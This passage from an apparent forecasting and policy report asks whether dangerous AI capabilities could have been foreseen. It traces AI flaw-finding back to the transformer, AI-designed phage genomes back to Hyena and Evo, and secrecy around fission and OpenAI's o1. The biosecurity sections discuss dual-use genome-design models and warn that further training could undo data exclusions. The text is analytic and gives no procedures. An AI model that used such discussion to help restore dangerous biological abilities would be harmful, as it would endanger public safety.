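The evidence was much stronger by 2020. In January, OpenAI researchers showed that language models improve predictably with more computing power, data and size. In May the company described GPT-3, and that summer users got it to write short pieces of code. Cremer's interviews from the same period show that informed people still disagreed about how far this progress would go. The GPT-3 paper lists possible misuses including phishing, spam and fraudulent essays, but does not list finding flaws in software.

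The first clear connection came in July 2021, with OpenAI's paper on Codex, a version of GPT-3 trained on public code. Codex solved 28.8 per cent of a set of short programming problems on the first attempt, while GPT-3 solved none. Nearly five years before Mythos, OpenAI also tested whether Codex could find security flaws, and reported that it did worse than even basic scanning tools.

| Date | Newest advance | Time left until April 2026 | Could a forecaster have connected it with finding flaws? |
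|---|---|---|---|
| September 2014 | Attention | 11 years 7 months | No |
| June 2017 | Transformer | 8 years 10 months | Almost certainly not |
| October 2018 | BERT | 7 years 6 months | Only as a guess |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | 5 years 11 months | Yes, with low confidence |
| July 2021 | Codex | 4 years 9 months | Yes, and OpenAI did |

The realistic lead time was therefore about five to six years, and almost none of it came from the citation record. People saw the connection when they used a model and found that it could write code. Five years would still have been enough time to fund a lot of repair work on widely used software.

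### Inputs that a citation graph leaves out

A perfect citation graph in 2017 would have lacked most of what turned the transformer into GPT-3. Training the larger of the transformer paper's two main models took about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³, more than 10,000 times as many. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing budgets of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a forecaster starting from the 2017 translation model would have expected an increase of about 70-fold in three years. The much larger actual increase depended on OpenAI's decision to spend millions of dollars on one model.

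The graph also leaves out training data. Codex learned from programs that millions of people had shared online, which researchers writing about attention had no reason to cite. The graph covers engineering only partly. Gundlach and colleagues mention methods for splitting one training run across many chips, which make large models feasible without making each operation more useful. Researchers publish some of these methods, but the methods would probably be at the edge of a graph of ideas about language, just as the graph record for BERT labelled computing power "peripheral".

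In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how much ideas contributed. They used data on 103 transformers and 127 other language models to estimate how much less computing power later methods need to reach the same performance. According to Gundlach and colleagues' summary of the study, better algorithms reduced this requirement about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, while the computing power used for training grew about 10 million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, computing power therefore contributed about 60 per cent of the combined increase.

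The transformer's own share was surprisingly small. Ho and colleagues put its gain at about 7-fold, and calculated

log(7) / log(20,000) ≈ 20%

of the total gain from algorithms over nine years, which they equate to nearly two years of progress. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 60-fold estimate to the same study, which would raise the share to about 41 per cent. Ho and colleagues also warn that their figure may be too low if the transformer made it easier to put large amounts of computing power to use.

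### Gains that appear only at scale

Gundlach and colleagues tested this last possibility by training small LSTMs and transformers with different amounts of computing power. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computing power than the LSTM to reach a fairly easy level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to 2017 computing budgets gave a gain of about 77-fold.

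The gain grows because the two designs improve at different rates. Each one's avoidable error falls as a power of the computing power *C* that goes into training, in proportion to *C*^(−*a*) for the transformer and *C*^(−*b*) for the LSTM. If both have to reach the same error, the saving from using a transformer grows in proportion to

*C*^(1 − *b*/*a*)

where *C* is the LSTM's budget. Suppose, with invented values, that *a* is 0.10 and *b* is 0.07. The exponent is then 0.3, and the saving doubles each time the budget grows tenfold. A saving of 8-fold in a small experiment would become 64-fold with 1,000 times the budget.

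This makes early identification much harder. A government laboratory that compared the two designs in small tests in 2017 would have seen a useful improvement, but no sign of how large the gap would become. Part of the 7.9-fold gain also comes from refinements that researchers added after 2017, so the original transformer would have looked even less impressive. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some methods might do worse than their rivals at small scale and better at large scale. A forecaster who relied on small tests would discard those methods.

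Most of the other innovations tested, such as new ways to keep training stable, each saved less than half of the computing power, and the saving did not grow with scale. The saving did grow for another innovation, a corrected rule for dividing computing power between a larger model and more data. OpenAI researchers proposed the original rule in 2020, and DeepMind researchers published a better one in 2022. The two rules give similar results at the scale of the original experiments but diverge for larger models.

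| Change | Estimated saving at 2023 budgets |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352-fold |
| Better division between model size and data | 3.7-fold |
| All other changes combined | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes account for 88 per cent of the total. This suggests that a forecaster should look for a few rare advances rather than expect many papers to contribute equally. But the largest models in the experiments had 29 million adjustable numbers, or parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. The 352-fold estimate is therefore a very long extrapolation, and a small error in either exponent would change it greatly. The total is also about 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold estimate. Better data and many small innovations outside the experiments may explain some of the difference.

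The results also complicate forecasts that extend a rate of algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that all use mixture of experts, a technique in which only part of the model processes each word. Their efficiency appears to grow by about 63 per cent a year when compared with an LSTM, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so that comparison shows no growth. A government that used the LSTM as its baseline could therefore see rapid progress even if nobody had invented anything new for years.

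### Whether another architecture would have served

The transformer was an enabling advance only if AI would have learned to find software flaws much later without it. ELMo and ULMFiT show that pretraining worked with LSTMs, so one possible history is that companies kept using LSTMs and bought more computing power. At 4.1-fold growth a year, we can estimate how long they would have taken to make up the difference:

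| Estimate of the transformer's gain | Extra computing power for an LSTM | Years of growth needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 7-fold | 1.4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at 2017 budgets | 77-fold | 3.1 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at 2023 budgets | 352-fold | 4.2 |

The delay could have been longer. LSTMs process words in order, which makes it hard to keep thousands of chips busy. A count of arithmetic operations doesn't reflect this problem. Companies might also have spent less if the results had been worse.

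On the other hand, without the transformer, researchers would probably have kept looking for something better. Facebook's convolutional system already processed words in parallel, and teams have since built improved LSTMs and other designs that compete with transformers on some tasks. Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on how to scale up LSTMs, whereas transformers have had years of refinement, so the measured gap between the two may partly reflect the difference in effort. As with any prerequisite that has substitutes, we can't tell from the historical record how much later progress depended on the transformer.

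A delay of one to four years seems a reasonable guess. That would make the transformer an enabling advance but a poor target for anyone who wanted to prevent the capability. A government that had managed to suppress it in 2017 would also have held back machine translation, search and much medical research, for a benefit that nobody could describe at the time.

### Abilities that arrive without a paper

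GPT-3 used nearly the same design as GPT-2, and OpenAI trained it in eight sizes. The largest model answered two-digit addition problems almost perfectly, while the second largest, with 13 billion parameters, got only about half right. No one had published a method for teaching language models to add, so a prerequisite graph could record the result afterwards but would have had no new idea to link it to.

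The ability to find software flaws seems to have developed in much the same way, since Mythos gained it from general training and OpenAI reports that stronger models find more flaws in Linux. Reinforcement learning and other improvements also contributed, but companies haven't published many of the details. A forecaster waiting for a paper on automated hacking with language models could therefore still have been waiting when models gained the ability.

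Some of these jumps may be easier to predict than they look. Suppose that exploiting a flaw takes ten steps, and the model must get every one right. If it succeeds at each step 80 per cent of the time, it completes the task about 11 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step, it completes the task about 60 per cent of the time. The rate of completed break-ins would seem to leap suddenly, but a forecaster who measured single steps would see steady progress and could extend the trend.

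To do this, a forecaster needs access to a series of models of different sizes and a test that the early ones mostly fail. Both existed by 2021. OpenAI had trained Codex in several sizes, and a funder could have paid to repeat OpenAI's flaw-finding test on every new model.

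## From a machine-learning architecture to AI-designed genomes

In September 2025, researchers in California reported the first working virus genomes written by AI. The viruses were bacteriophages, or phages, which infect only bacteria. King (2025), the first author, explained that the team chose phages partly because they are safe to test. The result still worried biosecurity specialists, because a program that can write a complete viral genome might eventually help someone write a dangerous one.

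The programs are derived from Hyena, a neural-network design that its inventors had tested on text and images two years and seven months earlier. This path is much shorter than the one from the transformer to finding software flaws, and each step has a public paper or release.

### From text to DNA

The attention operation in a transformer compares every item in its input with every other, so doubling the length of the input quadruples the work. Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023), in *Hyena Hierarchy*, replaced attention with two cheaper operations. The first is convolution, which gives each position *t* a weighted sum of everything up to that point:

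yₜ = Σₙ h(t − n) × uₙ

Here uₙ is the input at position *n*, and the weight h depends only on the distance between the two positions. The second operation, gating, multiplies the result by numbers calculated from the input, so the output also depends on what the input contains. Hyena alternates between the two operations. With a standard mathematical shortcut, the work for an input of length *L* grows roughly as *L* log *L*. Doubling the input from 32,768 items to 65,536 takes about 2.1 times as much work instead of four times.

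Hyena predicted text as well as a transformer of the same size with 20 per cent less computing, and on inputs of 64,000 items it ran 100 times as fast as attention. Poli and colleagues hoped that such methods would let models read whole textbooks, compose long pieces of music and process enormous images. They mentioned biology only as a field where transformers had already done well.

Four months later, some of the same researchers applied Hyena to DNA. The human genome has 3.2 billion letters, and changing one of them can alter how a protein works, so a model should ideally read long stretches one letter at a time. Earlier transformer models took in at most about 4,000 items at once, and many grouped several letters into each item to save space. In *HyenaDNA*, Nguyen, Poli and colleagues (2023) built a model that read up to a million single letters. It identified which of five mammals a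 piece of DNA came from with 61 per cent accuracy when given about 1,000 letters and 99.5 per cent when given a million. The researchers suggested that later models could design genes and protein complexes, but did not discuss misuse in the main text.

In December 2023, Poli, Wang and colleagues combined Hyena with some attention in *StripedHyena*. The first models with this design generated ordinary text. Evo followed two months later, with the same design but trained on 300 billion letters of DNA from bacteria, archaea and phages. *Sequence modeling and design from molecular to genome scale with Evo*, by Nguyen, Poli and colleagues, describes a model 1,000 times the size of HyenaDNA, trained on 100 times as much data.

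Hazy Research (2024), the Stanford group behind Hyena, now said explicitly that it wanted AI to generate an entire bacterial genome from scratch. Several biologists had asked what anyone would do with the ability to design DNA, and the group spent five months looking for a partner before it found the Arc Institute, a biology research centre in California. Evo generated sequences of about 650,000 letters, which its developers compared to a blurry image. The sequences broadly resembled bacterial DNA but lacked many of the genes a bacterium needs.

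Evo 2 followed in February 2025. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, describes its training on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, including DNA from plants and animals. When both models generated candidate genomes for a very simple bacterium, nearly 70 per cent of Evo 2's genes resembled known families, compared with 18 per cent of Evo 1's.

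Seven months later, *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* reported phage genomes that Evo 1 and Evo 2 had helped to design. King, Driscoll and colleagues published the final version in *Science* in August 2026 as *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*. It describes 16 working phages based on the natural phage ΦX174. One of them packs its DNA with a protein that is only distantly related to the one ΦX174 uses.

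| Step | Date | Taken from earlier steps | Months since last step | Had an earlier paper named this use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyena | February 2023 | Earlier long-sequence designs | – | – |
| HyenaDNA | June 2023 | The Hyena operation | 4 | No |
| Evo 1 | February 2024 | Hyena layers, with some attention; reading single letters | 8 | Partly: genes and protein complexes, but not genomes |
| Evo 2 | February 2025 | A revised version of Evo 1's design | 12 | Yes |
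| Working phages | September 2025 | Evo 1 and Evo 2 themselves | 7 | Yes: designing whole genomes |

### Whether the phages needed Hyena

The best evidence that Hyena mattered is a test the Evo team ran before choosing a design, in which they trained more than 300 models of four kinds on DNA. An improved transformer made worse predictions than the others at every computing budget, and the two designs based on Hyena improved fastest as budgets grew. But several of the people running the test had invented Hyena and probably knew best how to get good results from it. The test also measured how well a model predicts DNA, which is only a rough guide to how well it designs a virus.

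Hyena's main attraction was its ability to handle very long inputs, but designing the phages hardly required it. The ΦX174 genome has only about 5,400 letters. The Nucleotide Transformer, a DNA model from early 2023, could already take in about 6,000 letters at a time by reading them in groups of six. Long inputs would matter much more for designing a bacterium, whose genome is at least 100 times as long.

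The gain in speed was also smaller in large models. HyenaDNA was 160 times as fast as a transformer on a million letters, in a comparison of tiny two-layer models. At the size of Evo 2, the newer design was up to three times as fast as a well-optimised transformer on a million letters and up to 1.3 times as fast on 16,000. One reason is that attention's share of the computation grows with the ratio of input length to model width (how many numbers the model uses to represent each letter), and large models are much wider. Another is that Evo 2 keeps some attention layers. If computing budgets grow 4.1-fold a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues cited for notable AI models, developers could make up a threefold difference in speed in about nine months, but they would still have to overcome the transformer's weaker predictions.

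Even the contribution of the Evo models is uncertain. King's team combined them with other computer methods and laboratory screening, according to Drug Target Review. A review on PREreview praised the biology but objected that the preprint had not compared the models with explicit baselines, so it is hard to tell how much they added. Hyena is certainly upstream of the phages, but without it the phages might have arrived a year or so later, which would make Hyena at most a weak enabling advance.

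### What a forecaster could have seen in 2023

Someone looking at Hyena in February 2023 would have had little reason to think of viruses. It was the latest in one laboratory's series of long-sequence designs, including S4 and H3, and other groups had competing designs. Hazy Research's introduction to the work, *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023), described the laboratory's focus as time series, audio and, more recently, language. Stanford AI Lab noted that researchers had already used S4 to generate music and video. Hyena's early citations would mostly have come from work on text, so neither a citation map nor an early-warning system like DELPHI would have pointed to viruses.

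It would have worked better to reason backwards from what an AI system needs to write a genome. A forecaster could have listed a model that reads single DNA letters, a way to handle long sequences, a large collection of genomes, and biologists willing to test the results. By June 2023, *HyenaDNA* had clearly explained the first two needs. The forecaster could then have identified a class of designs to watch, though perhaps not Hyena itself, since Mamba, a rival published that December, also did better than the transformer in the Evo team's test.

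The overlap in authorship was another clue. Poli and Nguyen worked on Hyena, HyenaDNA and both versions of Evo, and King worked on Evo 2 before leading the phage project. In mid-2023, asking this small group about their plans would probably have been more informative than any analysis of their citations. It would also have revealed the search for a biology partner, which no dependency network would show.

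| When | What was public | Time until the phages | Could a forecaster have expected AI-designed genomes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Hyena, for text and images | 2 years 7 months | Almost certainly not |
| June 2023 | HyenaDNA, with a suggestion of designing genes | 2 years 3 months | Yes, with low confidence |
| February to March 2024 | Evo 1, with the stated goal of writing a genome | About 18 months | Yes |
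| February 2025 | Evo 2, with far more realistic genomes | 7 months | Yes, and soon |

A lead time of 18 months to two years is much shorter than the five or six years for AI systems that find software flaws. It is long enough to write a safety policy or start some defensive research, but probably not to develop a new vaccine or treatment and get it approved.

### Leaving viruses out of the training data

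The Evo developers saw a danger in 2024 and responded by leaving viruses that infect eukaryotes out of the training data. Eukaryotes are organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including people, animals and plants. The developers kept phages, because these infect bacteria. After Evo 1 appeared, outside experts warned that people might misuse open models of this kind. The developers worked with some of these experts on Evo 2 and left out the same viruses again.

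Brixi and colleagues tested whether the exclusion worked. Evo 2 was poor at predicting the genomes of the excluded viruses, and its scores were unrelated to how mutations affect the proteins of viruses that infect people. When testers tried to get it to produce such proteins, the output was effectively random. The model remained good at other tasks, including judging which mutations in human genes cause disease. For the model as released, the exclusion seems to have done what the developers wanted, with only a modest loss of performance elsewhere.

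The developers ran these tests themselves, though, and they warn that further training for a particular task might get around the exclusion. That matters because they released Evo 2 openly, with its code and training data, and nobody can recall a model once other people have copies. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, adds that AI agents may help users restore abilities that developers have filtered out of biological tools, though this is expert judgement, not a test result. Leaving out data raises the skill and effort that misuse requires, but a government shouldn't treat it as a permanent barrier.

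### Rating biological AI tools

Evo is one of a great many AI tools for biology. In 2025 RAND Europe, a policy research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published the Global Risk Index to find out which of them deserve the most attention. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, describes how it works:

1. Define the field. The researchers chose eight categories of tool, such as protein engineering, genome design and predicting the properties of pathogens.

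2. Find the tools. They collected 1,131, of which 890 came from the scientific literature, 196 from experts and 45 from targeted searches.

3. Shorten the list. They picked out 367 tools that might be at the frontier, then chose 57 that covered a range of tasks, designs and possible misuses.

4. Rate each finalist. The rating combines how useful the tool's abilities could be for causing harm with how mature and how easily available it is.

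The researchers rated 13 of the 57 tools "Red", meaning they recommend action, and 15 "Amber", meaning they recommend a case-by-case review. The other 29 needed no immediate action. More than 60 per cent of the Red tools were open source. The finalists came from 24 countries, so no single government could regulate them all.

The 57 tools were not a random sample, so the Red share of 23 per cent doesn't apply to all 1,131. As Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, the index does not name the finalists, so outsiders can't check the ratings. Withholding the names is understandable, since a public list of the most dangerous tools could help people who would misuse them. But outsiders also can't tell whether the method flagged Evo before the phages appeared, which would have been a good test of the method.

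The index is limited as a forecast because it rates tools that already exist. It also goes out of date quickly, since most of the finalists were less than 18 months old when the researchers did their work. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes a continuously updated successor that will search the web for new tools, use a language model to sort them, and send the most worrying to experts. If such a system had existed in February 2025 and had flagged Evo 2 on the day of its release, governments would have had seven months' warning before the phage result.

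Experts disagree about how urgent the risk is. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that existing studies were often speculative and that the tools of the time posed no immediate risk. After an exercise based on a fictional pandemic, NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, called the misuse of AI in biology a plausible near-term risk. In August 2026 the RAND researcher Steph Guerra told Axios that AI was advancing very fast in biology but had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026). The phages fit that description. They are a real advance in design, but ΦX174 is one of the smallest and best-studied viruses, and success with it is weak evidence that the same methods would work on viruses that infect people.

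### Architecture, data or application

The history of Evo is close to a natural experiment on whether dangerous capabilities come from a model's architecture or its training data. StripedHyena generates prose when trained on text, and nearly the same architecture generates DNA when trained on genomes. When some viruses are left out of the training data, it generates nothing useful for those viruses. The data therefore determine what the model can do. Changing the architecture while keeping the data seems to matter less, because the transformers in the Evo team's test also learned from DNA, though less efficiently.

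A forecaster could therefore have recognised the danger when a team set out to train a large model to write genomes, but not much earlier. The danger also depends on the application, since a model that only reads DNA to diagnose disease is less worrying than one that writes it. Guerra worries more about open data and tools from universities and research institutes than about drug companies' data, because the companies keep much of it private.

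US policy briefly reflected this. An executive order of October 2023 required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, but set the threshold at 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Even the lower threshold could miss risky models. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* warns that computing power may be a poor guide to a biological tool's risk, and Evo 1, at about 1.3 × 10²² operations, fell well below the threshold. Evo 2 used more than 20 times the threshold, but President Trump had revoked the order a month before the model was released.

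## Advances that were not published: nuclear fission and reasoning models

A forecaster could have followed the path from Hyena to AI-designed phages because the researchers published every step. But in 1940 American physicists stopped publishing their most important results on nuclear fission, and in 2024 OpenAI announced a new kind of AI model, the reasoning model, without explaining how it had trained the model. A dependency network built from papers omits such advances, which may be the ones a government most needs to know about.

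### How physicists recognised fission

In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann obtained a result that Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained as fission, the splitting of a uranium nucleus in two. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) collects physicists' first reactions. On 25 January 1939 John Dunning and his colleagues at Columbia University confirmed the discovery, and Dunning wrote in his notebook, "Here is real atomic energy!" The same day the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard told a banker that fission might lead to atomic bombs. In Berkeley, Robert Oppenheimer first offered a proof that fission was impossible. A few hours later he saw the evidence on a screen, and he was soon talking about bombs.

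Citation analysis could not have helped, because the discovery was only weeks old. The physicists recognised its significance because they had been discussing atomic explosives for decades. In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy compared the earth to a storehouse of explosives waiting for a detonator, and H. G. Wells put atomic bombs in a novel in 1914. By the 1930s physicists knew roughly how much energy atoms contained but had no practical way to release it. Szilard had worked out that they should look for an element that absorbed one neutron and released two, because it could sustain a chain reaction. He had reasoned backwards from the bomb to what SciPaths would call an unmapped prerequisite.

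Physicists could also calculate the danger. Splitting one uranium nucleus releases about 200 million electronvolts of energy, while burning one carbon atom releases about 4. A chain reaction grows if

*k* = *ν* × *p* > 1

where *ν* is the number of neutrons each fission releases and *p* is the share of them that cause another fission. If *k* is 2, the number of fissions doubles at each step, and about 80 steps are enough to split a kilogram of uranium. Everything therefore depended on *ν*. With two neutrons per fission, more than 50 per cent of them would have to cause another fission. With 3.5, only 29 per cent would.

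The experiments were quick too. Three American laboratories confirmed fission between 25 and 28 January.

But these experts had not predicted fission. Bohr responded that they had all been fools not to see it earlier. They also misjudged how soon a weapon could follow. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia, thought a chain reaction unlikely, and Badash and colleagues found that most physicists expected the next generation to build any weapon. The first bomb exploded six and a half years later. Knowing what was missing helped physicists recognise the enabling advance at once, but it did not help them foresee it.

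### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

In 1935, when there was still little to hide, Szilard suggested that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries, according to Weart in *Scientists with a secret*. Leading British physicists showed little enthusiasm for the idea. On 2 February 1939, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was also studying fission. By his account in *The Intellectual Migration*, he proposed that nobody publish if fission released neutrons and a chain reaction seemed possible. He mentioned in the letter that a cable might follow, but none came for weeks, and in March the French team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

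Szilard and Fermi's group at Columbia had found the same thing and asked the *Physical Review* to hold its papers. At the end of March, Szilard and his friends offered the French a more careful plan. Physicists would still submit papers to journals to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange copies privately.

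Two prominent British physicists agreed, but Joliot refused. He believed in open science, and his team doubted that everyone would keep the agreement. They also feared losing credit and research money, and expected copies to reach Germany anyway. An American news service had made matters worse by wrongly reporting that a Washington laboratory had already announced their result.

On 22 April the French team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In response, George Thomson decided to warn the British government, and physicists in Germany wrote to their education ministry and War Office.

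American physicists finally accepted secrecy in 1940, after war had begun in Europe. That spring Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so a reactor could use it to slow neutrons down. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish this, but he agreed when a senior colleague also asked. In May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new fissionable element, later named plutonium, and Szilard persuaded him to delay publication.

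Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then turned these private requests into a system. Journal editors agreed to send papers on fission to his committee, which released the harmless ones and circulated the others to a limited number of researchers. The government took no part. Authors kept their credit because Breit expected to publish the papers eventually with their original dates. Smyth's official American history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, dates Breit's proposal to April 1940, while Weart places it around June. According to APS News (2024), the *Physical Review* was not asked until 1946 to publish research withheld during the war.

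| Finding | When | Published at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrons can split uranium | December 1938 | Yes |
| Fission releases two or three neutrons | March 1939 | Yes |
| The rare isotope uranium-235 is the one that splits easily | March 1939 | Yes |
| Carbon can slow neutrons in a reactor | Spring 1940 | No |
| A reactor can make plutonium | Spring 1940 | No |
| Enough uranium-235 for a bomb can be separated | Spring 1940 | No |

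The secrecy probably hindered the German project. German scientists measured carbon later in 1940, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But the secrecy also misled allies, since the British still considered carbon an unlikely choice.

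The system also had a serious leak, since voluntary restraint fails whenever an author doesn't see the danger. In June 1940 two Berkeley physicists published the first step towards plutonium because they had not connected their work on new elements with fission.

Breit's plan would be much harder to repeat in AI because machine-learning researchers can put papers online without asking anyone. In Breit's time, nearly every important American physics paper passed through one editor's office.

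### What Flerov inferred from missing papers

Soviet physicists learned a lot from the papers that did appear. *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (February 1941) urged the government to organise military work on atomic energy, citing research published mostly abroad. In *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018), the historian explains that two other Soviet physicists used a British paper by Rudolf Peierls to calculate that a bomb might need only about 10 kilograms of uranium-235.

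In 1940 Georgii Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron. American physicists did not respond, and a colleague later recalled, in a passage quoted by JF Ptak Science Books, that this silence helped convince the Soviets that America was developing a bomb. Flerov then noticed that American journals no longer contained any new papers on nuclear physics. He correctly inferred from this that there was a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge that Soviet nuclear research restart, according to a 1995 review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books.

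This was a good inference because fission had been one of the busiest subjects in physics, and Flerov could name the people who should have been writing about it. The American papers had also begun to disappear well over a year before America entered the war, which made it less likely that the physicists had just moved to other war work, as most Soviet ones had.

How much the letter achieved is uncertain. A spy had already sent Moscow a British report in October 1941 showing that a bomb was feasible, but Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap, and the report led to no action. Stalin ordered a project in September 1942, after further intelligence had arrived. The absence of published papers also gave a late warning, because Flerov wrote nearly two years after Breit's committee began its work.

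### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long series of steps before it answers. OpenAI announced the first prominent one, o1, on 12 September 2024. In a difficult mathematics contest for American school students, o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems with one attempt at each, while the company's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12 per cent.

OpenAI disclosed that it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, and that scores rose with more training and more time spent reasoning. It did not publish the training method, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage. In a prerequisite graph, o1 would therefore have almost no arrows leading to it. This gap was important because reinforcement learning on code and other tasks was the last step on the path from attention to AI that finds software flaws.

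Several earlier papers had pointed in this direction:

| Date | Who published it | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | OpenAI | A second model can pick out correct solutions to school mathematics problems |
| January 2022 | Google | Models solve more problems when they write out their steps |
| March 2022 | Stanford and Google | A model improves by training on its own reasoning when that reasoning reached the right answer |
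| May 2023 | OpenAI | Feedback on each step can work better than feedback on the final answer |
| February 2024 | DeepSeek | A cheaper form of reinforcement learning improves mathematical reasoning |
| August 2024 | Berkeley and Google DeepMind | Extra computing while answering can sometimes beat a much larger model |

An outsider who read all six papers would have known most of the techniques needed to build a reasoning model, but not how to combine them. Many people guessed that o1 searched through a tree of possible steps, or that a second model graded each step. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, with a paper describing a simpler method.

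For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and a program gives each one a reward *r*, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The method then calculates

advantage = (*r* − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

and makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If one answer in four is right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right answer then has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.58. A version of the model trained only this way improved from 15.6 to 71 per cent on the same mathematics contest.

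If every answer in a group is wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. With 16 attempts at each problem, a model that succeeds 0.1 per cent of the time will produce a right answer in only 1.6 per cent of groups, while one that succeeds 15.6 per cent of the time will do so in about 93 per cent. The method therefore needed a strong model to start from, which may be why similar ideas had achieved less a few years earlier. A forecaster would have had to track the quality of ordinary language models as well as the papers on reasoning.

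Other companies did not wait for R1's paper:

| Release | Date | Days after o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Preview of R1 (DeepSeek) | 20 November 2024 | 69 |
| Preview of QwQ (Alibaba) | 28 November 2024 | 77 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (Google) | 19 December 2024 | 98 |
| R1 (DeepSeek) and Kimi k1.5 (Moonshot), both with papers | 20 January 2025 | 130 |

Competitors already knew from OpenAI's announcement that the approach worked, which was perhaps the most valuable part of the secret. Soviet bomb designers had the same advantage after Hiroshima, according to The New York Review of Books. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1, although OpenAI also alleged that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. Copying became much easier once DeepSeek published R1's method. Within days, researchers at Berkeley reproduced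 the basic effect in a small model, on a number game, for about $30.

Outsiders thus lacked a published method for a little over four months after the announcement, but the real gap was longer. Reuters reported in November 2023 that OpenAI's Q* project could solve simple mathematics problems, and later reported that this project had become the one behind o1. OpenAI therefore had some form of the advance at least 14 months before the R1 paper. Anthropic revealed Mythos's skill at finding software flaws in April 2026, 29 months after the Q* report but only 15 months after the paper. Someone who relied on publications would have lost about half of the lead time.

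### How much AI research companies withhold

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on publication. According to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), which reproduces part of the article, "strategic" papers on generative AI faced a six-month embargo, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Google published the transformer in 2017, but one researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers now. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) notes that the report drew on seven current and former DeepMind scientists. It is therefore good evidence that the policy changed, but it does not show how many papers the company held back.

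Paper counts give a rough idea of the scale. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counted generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025, crediting each institution in proportion to its share of each paper's authors. Google DeepMind had 969, OpenAI 64 and Anthropic 62, even though the last two counts include research posts on the companies' own websites. Company output fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind.

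We can't calculate from these numbers what share of their research the companies withhold, because nobody outside knows how much they did. A company may also publish less because its researchers are busy with products. But the papers the companies do publish are unusually influential, averaging about 78 citations each for the five companies in the study, compared with 22 for six leading universities. A citation map may therefore miss some of the most important papers when a company stops publishing, even if the total number of AI papers keeps growing.

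Companies also withhold whole models for a time. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and said it would not release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months. In 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Mythos. In both cases the company told the public, but it could have used the model internally and said nothing. Rules that apply on release might also not cover such a model. A commentator quoted in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* asks whether an oversight scheme proposed by the head of Google DeepMind would exempt a company that used a powerful model only to develop more powerful AI.

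### Other sources of information

Most leading companies publish a system card or model card, a report on a model's abilities and safety tests, when they release a model. These cards can reveal a dangerous capability, but they rarely explain which advance produced it. They appear only once the model exists, and they can arrive after its release. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports that Google released a six-page card for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after making a preview of the model public. The lawmakers complained that the card had no substantive detail about outside testing.

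Hiring can reveal a company's plans much earlier. In July 2023, 14 months before o1 was released, Noam Brown, known for AI that plays poker and the strategy game Diplomacy, announced that he was joining OpenAI to make the reasoning methods from such games more general. As with the small group behind Hyena and Evo, tracking the researchers was more informative than tracking citations. But it is hard to know which specialists to watch, because companies hire hundreds of researchers and most of their projects don't lead to anything like o1.

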